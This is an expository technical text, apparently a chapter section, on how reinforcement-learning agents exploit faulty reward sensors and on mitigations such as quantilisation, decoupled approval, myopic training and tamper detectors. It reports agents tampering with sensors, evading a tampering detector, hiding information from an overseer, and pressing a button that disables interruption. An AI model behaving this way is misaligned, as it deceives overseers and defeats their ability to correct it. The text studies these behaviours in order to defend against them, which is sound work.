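| Goal tiles | Algorithm | Observed reward | True reward |
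|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 |
| 1 | Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| 4 | Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 |

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, where the true reward was less than a tenth of that on an empty tile. Adding goal tiles hardly helped. The softmax version, which chooses more randomly, did slightly better but still spent most of its time on the corrupt tile.

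The corrupt tile paid only 0.1 more than a goal tile, so a fault that inflates the reward slightly can be enough to attract an agent. The observed reward also gave little warning. An engineer who expected about 0.9 from a successful agent would have taken 0.92 as a sign of success.

The corrupt tile was easy to reach in such a small grid, but with a real fault, an agent may have to accept a long period of low reward before it benefits.

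### When overheating the tank pays

Suppose the tank is sealed, so the water can get hotter than 100 °C, and thermometer A sticks at 80 °C once the tank passes 110 °C. The agent sets the heater power every 100 seconds. At full power, the water takes about 20 of these steps to go from 80 to 110 °C. The error grows from 0 to 30 °C over those steps, so the average reward is about −15 a step. After that, the observed reward is 0 while the thermometer stays stuck.

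Normal control earns about −0.4 a step. With discount factor γ, the two options are worth

- normal control: −0.399 / (1 − γ)
- overheating: −15 × (1 − γ²⁰) / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor | Normal control | Overheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −399 | −297 |
| 0.99 | −40 | −273 |

An agent that maximises observed reward should overheat the tank with γ = 0.999 but not with γ = 0.99. With the shorter horizon of γ = 0.99, the benefit comes too late to make up for the 20 bad steps.

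The same calculation works for other faults. If reaching the fault costs c per step for k steps, compared with normal behaviour, and then gains g per step, exploiting it pays when

γᵏ > c / (c + g)

For the tank, c = 14.6, g = 0.4 and k = 20, so overheating gives the agent a higher return than normal control when γ is above about 0.9987. If the thermometer became noisier, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, normal control would yield a reward of only −2.4 per step and the threshold would fall to about 0.991. The agent therefore has more incentive to break a sensor completely when it is already poor.

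The threshold also depends on how often the agent acts. If it set the power every second, reaching 110 °C would take about 2,000 steps, and even γ = 0.999 would be low enough to prevent overheating. Engineers should therefore compare horizons in hours as well as discount factors. Shortening the horizon may also make the agent stop doing useful things whose benefits take a long time to appear.

### Conditions for exploitation

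Three conditions make exploitation likely:

- The fault raises the observed reward.
- The agent's actions can cause the fault or lead to a state where it occurs, at a cost that the extra reward outweighs.
- The agent is still learning from the observed reward, or it plans by predicting that reward.

The table applies these conditions to a tank agent that is still learning.

| Fault in thermometer A | Raises observed reward? | Can the agent cause it? | Likely result |
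|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks at 80 °C at a random time | yes | no | agent learns nothing more |
| Reads 4 °C low | no | no | water rises to 84 °C |
| Loose cable, filled in as 0 °C | no | no | very low reward whatever the agent does |
| Sticks at 80 °C above 110 °C | yes | yes, by heating | overheating, if the horizon is long |
| Blanked by rapid heater switching, filled in as 80 °C | yes | yes, by switching | rapid switching |

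The second row shows that a fault can mislead an agent even when the agent doesn't exploit it. The agent didn't cause the bias and gains nothing from it, but still learns to aim for the wrong temperature.

Ending training stops an agent from learning to exploit new faults, but it doesn't remove habits the agent has learned. If a policy learned to overheat the tank, it may keep doing so after deployment, even if the thermometer is replaced.

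A planner can exploit a fault without any further training. Once its model predicts that the reading will be 80 °C whenever the water is above 110 °C, a planner that scores plans by their predicted readings may choose to overheat the water, while one that scores them by predicted water temperature won't. Errors in the model can also suggest exploits that don't exist. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which an agent trained inside a learned model of the video game Doom found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in the model but not in the game itself.

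The value calculation can also underestimate the risk, because agents may exploit a fault even when completing the task as intended would earn more observed reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports tests in DoorKey, a simulated room where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The agents also earned reward for keeping some measured "needs" low, and had an extra action that tampered with this measurement. Most episodes (73–92%) got as far as the key, but the agents went on to open the door in just 14–17% of them. Their discounted return was about 0.7, less than half of what the best solutions earned. Tampering gave them an easy reward early on, and most never learned to do better.

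*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse. Agents solved a DoorKey task with all 20 random seeds, but with only 4 of 20 when they had a free "reset" action that was a shortcut to extra reward. Agents with the shortcut also learned less than agents trained without any extra reward, although that comparison used different seeds. Counting how often agents use such actions is less informative. *Satisfied, Not Solving* labels an agent a "looper" if it uses the tamper action more than five times per episode, but an agent acting at random would use it about 91 times in a full-length episode.

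An agent will exploit the fault only if the fault gives more reward than the agent has learned to earn so far, but that reward doesn't have to exceed the most the agent could earn. An agent at the start of training is therefore more vulnerable than one that already does the task well.

### Accidental drift and deliberate tampering

An agent can learn to exploit a fault by accident, even if it has no representation of the sensor. It comes across the fault while doing something else and receives more reward, and training reinforces whatever it did just before.

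This can happen easily in the tank. A new agent that explores by choosing random powers between 0 and 1,000 watts would average 500 watts, which heats the water towards 120 °C. The water would pass 110 °C after about three hours. An agent that starts with the plain policy and varies the power by only 50 watts would stay far below 110 °C and never discover the fault.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) observed this kind of drift in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. A simulated robot arm had to reach targets, but holding its tip in one small region for 15 steps gave a false bonus of 50. Random movements were very unlikely to trigger the bonus, but the agent consistently discovered it by doing the task correctly when a target happened to lie in that region.

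An agent tampers deliberately when it chooses an action because of the action's predicted effect on the measurement. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Two of the three examples given beside it are also hypothetical. The third, people using virtual reality to fool themselves, is real.

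*MONA* (2025) includes a simulated example of sensor tampering. An agent has to push a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. There are two blocks, so the agent pushes one in front of the camera, which keeps the episode going and lets it collect the reward more than once. The agent was produced by value iteration, which calculates the best action in every state from a full description of the simulated world, so it didn't have to discover this strategy by trial and error. This kind of tampering requires prediction but no human-like motive.

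A repair can help distinguish a planner that exploits a faulty sensor from a policy that has drifted into doing so. If engineers replaced the tank's thermometer and updated the agent's model, a planner that was overheating the tank to make the thermometer stick would stop at once, whereas a policy that had drifted into overheating would continue until enough low rewards had changed it.

Engineers can get more warning of drift than of tampering by a planner. In drift, the agent first encounters the fault by accident and then gradually changes its behaviour, and both appear in the training records if anyone logs the true reward. A planner with an accurate model of the sensor could tamper with it at the first opportunity.

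### Simulated sensor failures

Opryshko and colleagues also built two simulated faults that resemble real sensor failures. On the four-legged Ant robot, hard footfalls at high speed saturated a simulated accelerometer and inflated the reward. The running robot HalfCheetah had a downward-facing optical-flow sensor, which estimates speed from the apparent motion of the ground. This sensor failed when the robot's front tip was too low. Agents trained with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, pursued the false reward in both cases. On Ant, the TD3 agent also earned a lower true return than an agent trained on the correct reward.

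Both faults meet the conditions for exploitation, since the robot could cause them by changing how it ran. But the bonuses were very large. The Ant bonus was ten times the contact force and began when the force exceeded 400, so it was worth at least 4,000 points a step, while normal running earns only a few. A real accelerometer that overestimated speed by 20% would provide a much weaker incentive. These experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to trigger a sensor fault, but not that they would do so with a realistic reward.

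An agent that explores better can find faults in a reward sensor that earlier agents missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. It was scored as succeeding in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate, but it was actually staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes every monster on the screen change appearance at random, and the scoring software gave the reward when a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. A reward sensor that was safe with one agent may therefore not be safe with a more capable one.

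### Robots rewarded by cameras and learned classifiers

Many robots get their reward from a camera, with a person or a neural network judging the images. Dharna and colleagues describe an early case in which people compared video clips of a robot claw that was supposed to grasp objects. The claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

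Neural networks make similar mistakes. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can learn to reach situations unlike the classifier's training examples, where the classifier wrongly reports success. Newer models still have this problem. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it on the towel, but only two out of five to a robot that successfully opened a drawer. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and found that scores that are easier to obtain and more frequent tend to reveal less about whether the robot did the task.

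*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a robot trains on such scores. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a neural network, scored each attempt from camera images and the written instruction. For comparison, other copies of the policy trained on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. All training took place in simulation, and the policies then controlled a real arm without further training.

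| Training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on reward | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Correct reward | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's scores made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. An engineer who checked only the success rate would have missed the problem. Robometer's overall accuracy would have looked reassuring too. Robometer ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time, because most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise. It ranked a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

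Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule that engineers can also use before training. Many algorithms penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even if it doesn't have the highest score.

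For example, suppose this doubles the weight of both successes and wrong-drawer attempts compared with other failures. Successes then rise from 17.2% to 26% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14.1% to 21%, while the share of attempts that achieve little falls.

To apply the rule, engineers run the initial policy, sort its attempts by what actually happened, and compare the groups' scores. Luo and colleagues did this for a second task, stacking a cube when a similar cube was nearby. They predicted that training would increase mistakes in one of three arrangements. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

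The same check would be useful for faulty sensors. If runs with a fault have a higher observed reward than runs without one, training will probably favour the fault wherever the agent can influence it. But the check only covers outcomes that the initial policy already produces. The tank's plain policy never reaches 110 °C, so its runs would not reveal the fault there.

### Real equipment and broken parts

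No physical part broke in any of these cases. The cameras worked properly, but the judgement based on their images was wrong. The accelerometer and optical-flow failures were simulated.

Cases with physical equipment are rarer, and the best-known ones also involve equipment that worked properly. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) describes a real robot that learned to walk using a reward for forward speed. The researchers first measured speed relative to the robot's body, so falling on its head counted as moving forward quickly, and the robot learned to dive forward. They fixed this by measuring speed along the ground.

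Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm configured physical circuits to produce a steady signal. Some circuits instead amplified radio waves from nearby computers. They scored well because the amplified signal looked steady enough during the two-millisecond test. The equipment was working, but the test was too short to distinguish these circuits from oscillators, which generate their own signal.

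Real robots don't always exploit inaccurate measurements. The walking robot's later speed estimates were consistently too low, yet it still learned to walk well. This fits the conditions above, because underestimating speed results in no extra reward.

Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) provide a more demanding test in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*. A small humanoid robot learned to dribble a football into a goal, and all of its reward was calculated from its own estimates of where it and the ball were. It received 10 points whenever it estimated that the ball had crossed the line. These estimates were sometimes wrong, so Gao and colleagues counted real goals separately. After about an hour of training, the robot scored from all five test positions, and they report no exploitation of the false goals.

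That is encouraging, but a robot has little time to find a weakness in an hour. The reward also discouraged one obvious trick, because the robot lost points when it couldn't see the ball.

The lack of cases with broken hardware is weak evidence that they can't happen. If a sensor breaks once a year on average, the chance that it breaks during a one-hour experiment is about 1 in 9,000. If it did break, researchers would probably stop the experiment and replace it. Machines that learn for months in service are more likely to encounter such a fault, but less likely to have an independent measurement that would reveal it.

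### Can an agent steer a hardware fault?

A sceptic could argue that this problem hardly applies to hardware, because wires come loose and components age whatever the agent does, and a broken sensor is more likely to produce nonsense than a perfect score. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues say that the corrupt states in their own examples are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corrupt states were randomly distributed.

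A simple calculation partly supports the sceptic. Suppose there are 1,000 states whose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% of them are corrupt. If each corrupt state shows a random reward from the same range, the state with the highest observed reward has only a 1% chance of being corrupt. But if corrupt states always show the maximum, the agent will almost certainly choose one. The risk therefore depends mostly on the value that a failed sensor produces.

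Software often sets that value. In the tank, filling a missing reading with 0 °C gives a very low reward, while filling it with the usual average of 80 °C gives a perfect one. The average is a natural choice, and for any agent that has to keep something at a target, it is likely to be close to that target. This can give the agent an incentive to exploit a loose connection that would otherwise be harmless.

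The claim that agents can't influence hardware faults is also too broad, because a machine's own actions can produce heat, vibration, moisture and electrical interference, all of which can cause sensor faults. Sensors can fail without being damaged, too. Schiaparelli's rotation sensor gave false readings because the lander rotated faster than the sensor could measure, and a learning robot could exceed a sensor's range in the same way.

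The sceptic has a stronger case when the fault is permanent, because an agent that learns by trial and error usually has to experience a fault several times before it learns to cause it. If thermometer A sticks permanently the first time the water passes 110 °C, every later action earns the same reward, so the agent can't learn what caused the fault. Temporary faults, such as a saturated sensor or a short circuit that dries out, can happen repeatedly, which gives the agent a chance to learn how to cause them.

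A large fleet can also provide examples of the fault. If 1,000 tanks share one policy and pool their data, a permanent fault that happens once in each tank can appear 1,000 times in the training data. A planner may need no examples if its model already describes the fault.

Even if an agent can't steer most faults, one that it can steer may be enough. If each of 20 faults had an independent 2% chance of meeting all the conditions, the chance that at least one did would be 33%. Engineers should therefore check each fault separately, starting with those that are reversible and leave the reading close to its target.

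## Protecting the reward signal from sensor faults

When a detector flags a fault in the sensor that an agent's reward depends on, the learning software can substitute a reward value for each affected step, discard those steps or stop learning until the sensor works again. If the agent can influence the fault, the wrong choice may teach it to cause the fault or to hide it.

### Scoring steps while a sensor is suspect

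In the heated tank, the reward is minus the error in degrees, so the best possible score is 0. Ordinary control scores about −0.4 per step. As before, switching the heater rapidly makes thermometer A cut out, but this time a flag reports the fault. The table shows what the agent gains by raising the flag.

| Rule for flagged steps | Score per step | Gain over normal control |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in zero | 0 | 0.4 |
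| Hold the last value | about −0.05, if the agent picks its moment | 0.35 |
| Assume the worst (water at room temperature) | −60 | −59.6 |
| Discard the data | none | depends on the agent's starting estimates |
| Stop learning | none | none, if the software values the last valid step correctly |

Zero is a perfect score here, and a poor controller gains even more from raising the flag. An agent that holds the water at 70 °C earns −10 a step, so raising the flag improves its score by 10. If the designers had defined the reward as 10 minus the error, each flagged step would instead lower the score of an agent with an error of 0.4 by 9.6. Whether zero is a safe filler therefore depends on the added constant, which does not change the best policy when the thermometer works.

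Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested zero-filling with positive rewards in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*. A simulated robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. It saw these rewards only if it chose to be monitored, which deducted 0.2 points. With unseen rewards set to 0, watering a dry plant counted as 0.8 when monitored and 0 otherwise, so the robot kept choosing to be monitored throughout training. In the tank, zero-filling would instead push the agent towards losing its thermometer.

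Holding the last value works for brief gaps because the water temperature changes slowly. In a long outage, it gives every action the same score. An agent could also exploit it by cutting off the thermometer right after a reading close to the target. About one reading in six is within 0.1 °C of the target, and holding such a reading keeps the score near −0.05 until the thermometer works again.

Assuming the worst about a missing reward removes an agent's incentive to raise the sensor-fault flag. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to rewards that an agent can never observe. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never finds out which. The agent assumes that left leads to a snake, so it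 goes up to the gold. This policy is minimax-optimal, meaning that it is the best policy for the worst world that fits the agent's observations.

But pessimism can stop an agent from trying actions whose rewards are merely hard to observe, so Kazemipour and colleagues add a second learning process that trains the agent to seek out every reward it can observe. In the tank, an agent might avoid full power even when the water is cold, because the thermometer sometimes cuts out at that setting. Pessimism also turns random outages into a large source of noise. If the thermometer is down 1% of the time and each of those steps scores −60, the standard deviation of the reward rises from 0.3 to about 6. The agent then needs roughly 400 times as many steps to estimate its average reward equally well.

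Discarding flagged steps leaves the agent's old estimates in place, even if they are wrong. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. If it starts with equally high estimates for both coins, it keeps collecting the near one because it never observes a reward that would correct its estimate.

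The tank's agent could make the same mistake. Many simple learning programs start every estimate at 0. With γ = 0.99, normal control is worth about −40, and the estimates for ordinary actions fall towards that value as the agent learns. If the software discards every step in which the agent disables the thermometer, the estimate for that action stays at 0, so the action looks best.

Stopping learning altogether is the simplest protection, if the software handles the last valid step correctly. If it records that step as the end of the run, it treats all later reward as zero, which is 40 points more than normal control earns. The software should instead value the last state using the agent's current estimate of the reward that normally follows it.

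### Estimating the missing reward

The reward still exists when a fault hides it from the agent, although these rules all treat it as lost. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) separates the reward that the world generates from the process that shows it to the agent. If a household robot spills water, the spill is just as bad when its owner is out as when the owner is watching. The robot should not conclude that all unwatched behaviour is equally good, or that damaging a sensor is a way to avoid bad scores. The convergence results for this model assume that every reward the agent sees is correct, so they cover announced faults but not silent ones.

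In the tank, the software can estimate the missing reward from thermometers B and C, or from the heater model if all three thermometers fail. If the agent turns off the heater during an outage, the predicted temperature falls and so does the estimated reward.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a neural network on only the monitored steps to predict the plant robot's reward. The robot then learned from the predictions. It soon stopped using monitoring, which carried a penalty, and came close to the best possible return. Another robot, which learned only from steps with an observed reward, kept using monitoring whenever it watered a plant.

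The network's predictions were less reliable for things whose rewards had never been observed. When monitoring covered only the left half of the room, the robot still watered plants properly on both sides. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one carried a one-point penalty. The robot watered the cacti about as often as it watered the plants, because it had never observed that penalty.

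Their remedy was to train 500 reward networks and optimise the policy against the most pessimistic ones. On one unfamiliar type of plant, this cut watering from 4.0 times per episode to about 0.8, while the robot watered ordinary plants somewhat more often. The 4.0 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.0. A tank's designers already know the right score for water at any temperature, so they need only a trustworthy estimate of the temperature, not a learned reward network.

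### Cross-checking the reward

Fault flags don't help when a sensor fails without raising one. In one example, a house robot can observe the reward for showering only in the shower, where its sensor is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state also learn the reward of another. The robot could then ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

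They prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if each one meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can assess it from a trusted state, where feedback is never corrupt, or
- the agent can assess it from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that can corrupt feedback.

The second condition works because at most q reports are wrong, so more than q are right and the majority is correct.

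Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states corrupts feedback. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), or (0, 0) if the second state is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first is. With decoupled feedback, each state gives the agent a report on both states. If both reports are (0, 1), those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

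The same reasoning applies to instruments. Suppose there are two tanks and two thermometers, and at most one thermometer is faulty. If thermometer A measures only tank 1 and finds it too cold, while B measures only tank 2 and finds it at the right temperature, either reading could be wrong. If both thermometers measure both tanks and agree on each, the readings must be right.

If two thermometers disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so a guarantee against one faulty thermometer requires three, as in two-out-of-three voting. For common-cause faults, q, the number of faulty instruments the guarantee must tolerate, has to include every instrument that one cause can disable. If a single power supply can corrupt three thermometers, q is 3 and the guarantee requires at least seven thermometers, or one trusted instrument. Adding identical thermometers would not help if they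 all stuck at 80 °C once the water passed 110 °C. A pressure gauge on the sealed tank would be more useful, because steam pressure rises with temperature.

The proof shows that learning is possible, but its upper limit on the expected learning time is high. The limit is 4D × |A|²ᴰ × |S|³ steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, taking the fastest route. An open 5-by-5 grid with five actions has D = 8, which gives about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The real time would be far shorter, since the proof relies on the agent wandering at random.

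Everitt and colleagues conclude that careful human evaluations in a laboratory can meet the conditions, since the laboratory can serve as the trusted state. A robot that infers its goal by watching a person is less safe. If it misreads the person's actions in one state, and no other state provides evidence about that state's reward, it can permanently prefer the wrong state.

### Choosing at random among good options

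Where no cross-check is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. This makes a corrupt state with a perfect score only one of many candidates.

To see how well this can work, let n be the number of states, with at most q of them corrupt. Assume that high rewards are common enough for at least (1 − δ)n states to reach the threshold. In the worst case, all the corrupt states are on the list and have a true reward of 0. The agent's average true reward is then at least

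δ × [1 − q / ((1 − δ)n)]

This is highest when δ = 1 − √(q/n), where it equals (1 − √(q/n))². No policy can earn more than 1 a step, so the average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. With 1% it is 0.19, and with 10% it is 0.53.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on the 25-tile grid in which Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs and, for the quantilising agents, the standard deviation between runs.

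| Goal tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.13 ± 0.27 | 0.05 ± 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.50 ± 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.35 | 0.67 ± 0.39 | 0.77 ± 0.32 |

Quantilisation did much better than Q-learning on average, but its results varied widely because each run depended on which tile the agent happened to choose. If the agent chose evenly among four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, it would receive a reward of 0.9 on a goal tile in four runs out of five, and nothing on the corrupt tile in the other. The average would be 0.72 and the standard deviation 0.36, close to the measured values. Across a fleet of machines, about one in five would end up doing something useless or harmful.

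With one goal tile, the agent earned only 0.05 at δ = 0.8, the value the formula recommends when one tile in 25 is corrupt. The formula assumes that at least five tiles have a reward of 0.8 or more, but this grid had only one.

Quantilisation would also work badly for the tank, because it helps only when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose the agent chooses a target between 50 and 150 °C, in whole degrees, and thermometer A reads 80 °C whenever the tank is hotter than 110 °C. Only three targets (79, 80 and 81) truly score −1 or better, but all 40 targets above 110 °C appear perfect. An agent choosing at random among these 43 targets would overheat the tank 93% of the time.

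Some kinds of randomness give less protection than this. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one, an agent that picks its actions partly at random will nearly always reach the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the good one. Everitt and colleagues describe a version for agents that can't stay in one state, but it would have to evaluate every possible policy, which is impractical. Its guarantee is also much weaker if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

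### Scoring a different action from the one taken

Decoupling can also apply to actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is in the long run. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely in future, depending on the score.

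Suppose the tank's agent either holds the power steady, which has a true approval of 1, or switches the heater rapidly, which has a true approval of 0. Switching also causes interference that adds 5 to whatever score the agent receives at that moment. The agent currently takes each action half the time.

| Average score received | Hold steady | Switch rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| For the action taken | 1 | 5 |
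| For a separate query | 3.5 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the bonus always goes to switching, so the agent learns to switch. In the second row, half the queries about either action arrive during interference, so both actions gain 2.5 and holding steady still scores 1 more than switching.

Let d be the true approval of query k in state s, and c the error that the fault adds. Policy-gradient training changes the policy in proportion to (d + c) × ∇log π(k | s), where ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws k independently of the action that caused the error, the average contribution of c is the average of c times the average of ∇log π(k | s). The second average is always zero, since raising the probability of one action lowers the others, so the error does not change the average update.

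This proof covers errors that add the same amount regardless of the query. A score that sticks at a constant during interference also does little harm, although the agent can't learn from a score that is always stuck. If the score sticks at 5 in the example, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so holding steady still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

The method doesn't protect the supervisor's own information from sensor faults. If the supervisor sees 76 °C when the water is at 80 °C, the supervisor will rate extra heat too highly. That error depends on the query, so decoupling doesn't cancel it.

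Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's score as the distance between two blocks. The agent was supposed to collect apples, but it could also change its score by moving a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | True return |
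|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval for a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Correct reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. Approval for a separate query gave the same rate, but most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval and optimising only one step ahead, which cut tampering from 78% to 18%. A version based on Q-learning showed the same pattern, with 26% tampering under approval of the action taken and 12% under approval for a separate query.

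The approval scores came from another agent, which had already trained on correct rewards. Real projects seldom have such a well-informed supervisor, so these results show that the training method works when the approval scores are good, but not how to get good scores.

### Limiting how far ahead the agent optimises

*MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), developed at Google DeepMind, trains an agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training ignores rewards from later steps, so the agent gains nothing from setting up a false reward in advance unless the overseer approves of the action that does so.

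In the block-pushing task, the agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. Without discounting, blocking the camera to score a second time increases its total reward if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The agent blocked the camera when it had a long horizon, but pushed in one block as intended when it had a one-step horizon and accurate approval. When noise was added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for it to do the task and too short for it to block the camera.

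The approval in this test came from a policy that already did the task properly, so it largely specified what the agent should do. The test is good evidence that a short horizon removes the incentive to block the camera, but weaker evidence that overseers could guide an agent through an unfamiliar task.

The basis for the overseer's approval also matters. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicants' nationality, then decided whether to grant the loans. In one version, the overseer's approval depended on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model then made. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, so the exploit returned. For the tank, an engineer should therefore approve a heater setting because it seems sensible in advance, not because thermometer A later gave a good reading.

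A short horizon would prevent only one of the tank's two exploits. Overheating takes about 750 steps, or 21 hours, to make up for the reward it first loses, so an agent that counts only the next 20 hours of reward has no reason to start. The agent can still control the tank well, since the heater can warm the water by more than 1.5 °C in a single step. Rapid switching increases reward immediately, so a short horizon alone doesn't discourage it. *MONA* acknowledges this limit and leaves single-step exploits to other methods, such as better oversight.

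Training an agent this way also limits its performance, because it won't learn good long-term strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The loss is modest for a water heater but could be serious where the overseer knows little about the task.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Another approach is to look for signs that the agent has interfered with a measurement. Uesato and colleagues used labelled examples to train a neural network to recognise tampering in REALab. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that hadn't trained against it. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%.

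The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% without the detector. It tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. It had learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, which the detector didn't recognise. High accuracy on old examples is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will perform once an agent earns reward by evading it.

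The tank's frozen-value check, which raises an alarm after ten identical readings, could fail in the same way. If interference from switching makes thermometer A read exactly 80 °C and the agent loses points for each alarm, it could learn to stop switching after nine seconds, let one normal reading through and start again. Because of the penalty, it would have learned to hide the fault from the engineers as well.

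*MONA* compares training against a weak monitor to selecting for antibiotic-resistant bacteria. It is safer to keep at least one detector out of training. Engineers can use it to decide when to stop and investigate, and the agent gets no reward for evading it. If they keep discarding agents that the detector catches and retraining until one passes, they still select somewhat for evasion, so they should fix the cause of each alarm before retraining.

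*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) called for more and better tests of such detectors. It also called for researchers to train a policy and measure success more directly, and the REALab result shows why this matters.

### What safe mode teaches the agent

When a fault triggers safe mode, a fallback controller replaces the learned policy. If the training software records this as the end of the run, the tank's agent avoids all future negative rewards by entering safe mode and can learn to seek it. If the reward were 10 minus the error, normal control would have a discounted return of about 960 with γ = 0.99, and the agent would learn to avoid safe mode instead. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the same point about shutdown. If shutdown gives a return of zero, an agent gains by preventing it when its expected future reward is positive and by causing it when that reward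 is negative.

One of the test worlds in that paper has a tile where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped, and a button that disables the interruption. An agent that maximises its reward presses the button. The equivalent in the tank would be an agent that learned to keep a fault just below the alarm limit to stay in control.

Researchers call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attributes the formal definition to Orseau and Armstrong. The agent must still learn a policy that would eventually be optimal if the interruptions stopped.

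Q-learning meets this definition if it explores enough. It values each action by the reward that follows plus the estimated value of the best next action, even if a different action is taken. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the estimated value of the action that is actually taken next. If the fallback controller takes over and lets the water cool, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the action that led to the handover, whereas Q-learning still values that action as if the best next action had been taken.

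Policy-gradient methods aren't safely interruptible either, though *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that a simple modification can sometimes fix this. This matters because many of the robots in earlier sections were trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method. But choosing Q-learning doesn't make the reward trustworthy, as its results on the grid with the corrupt tile show.

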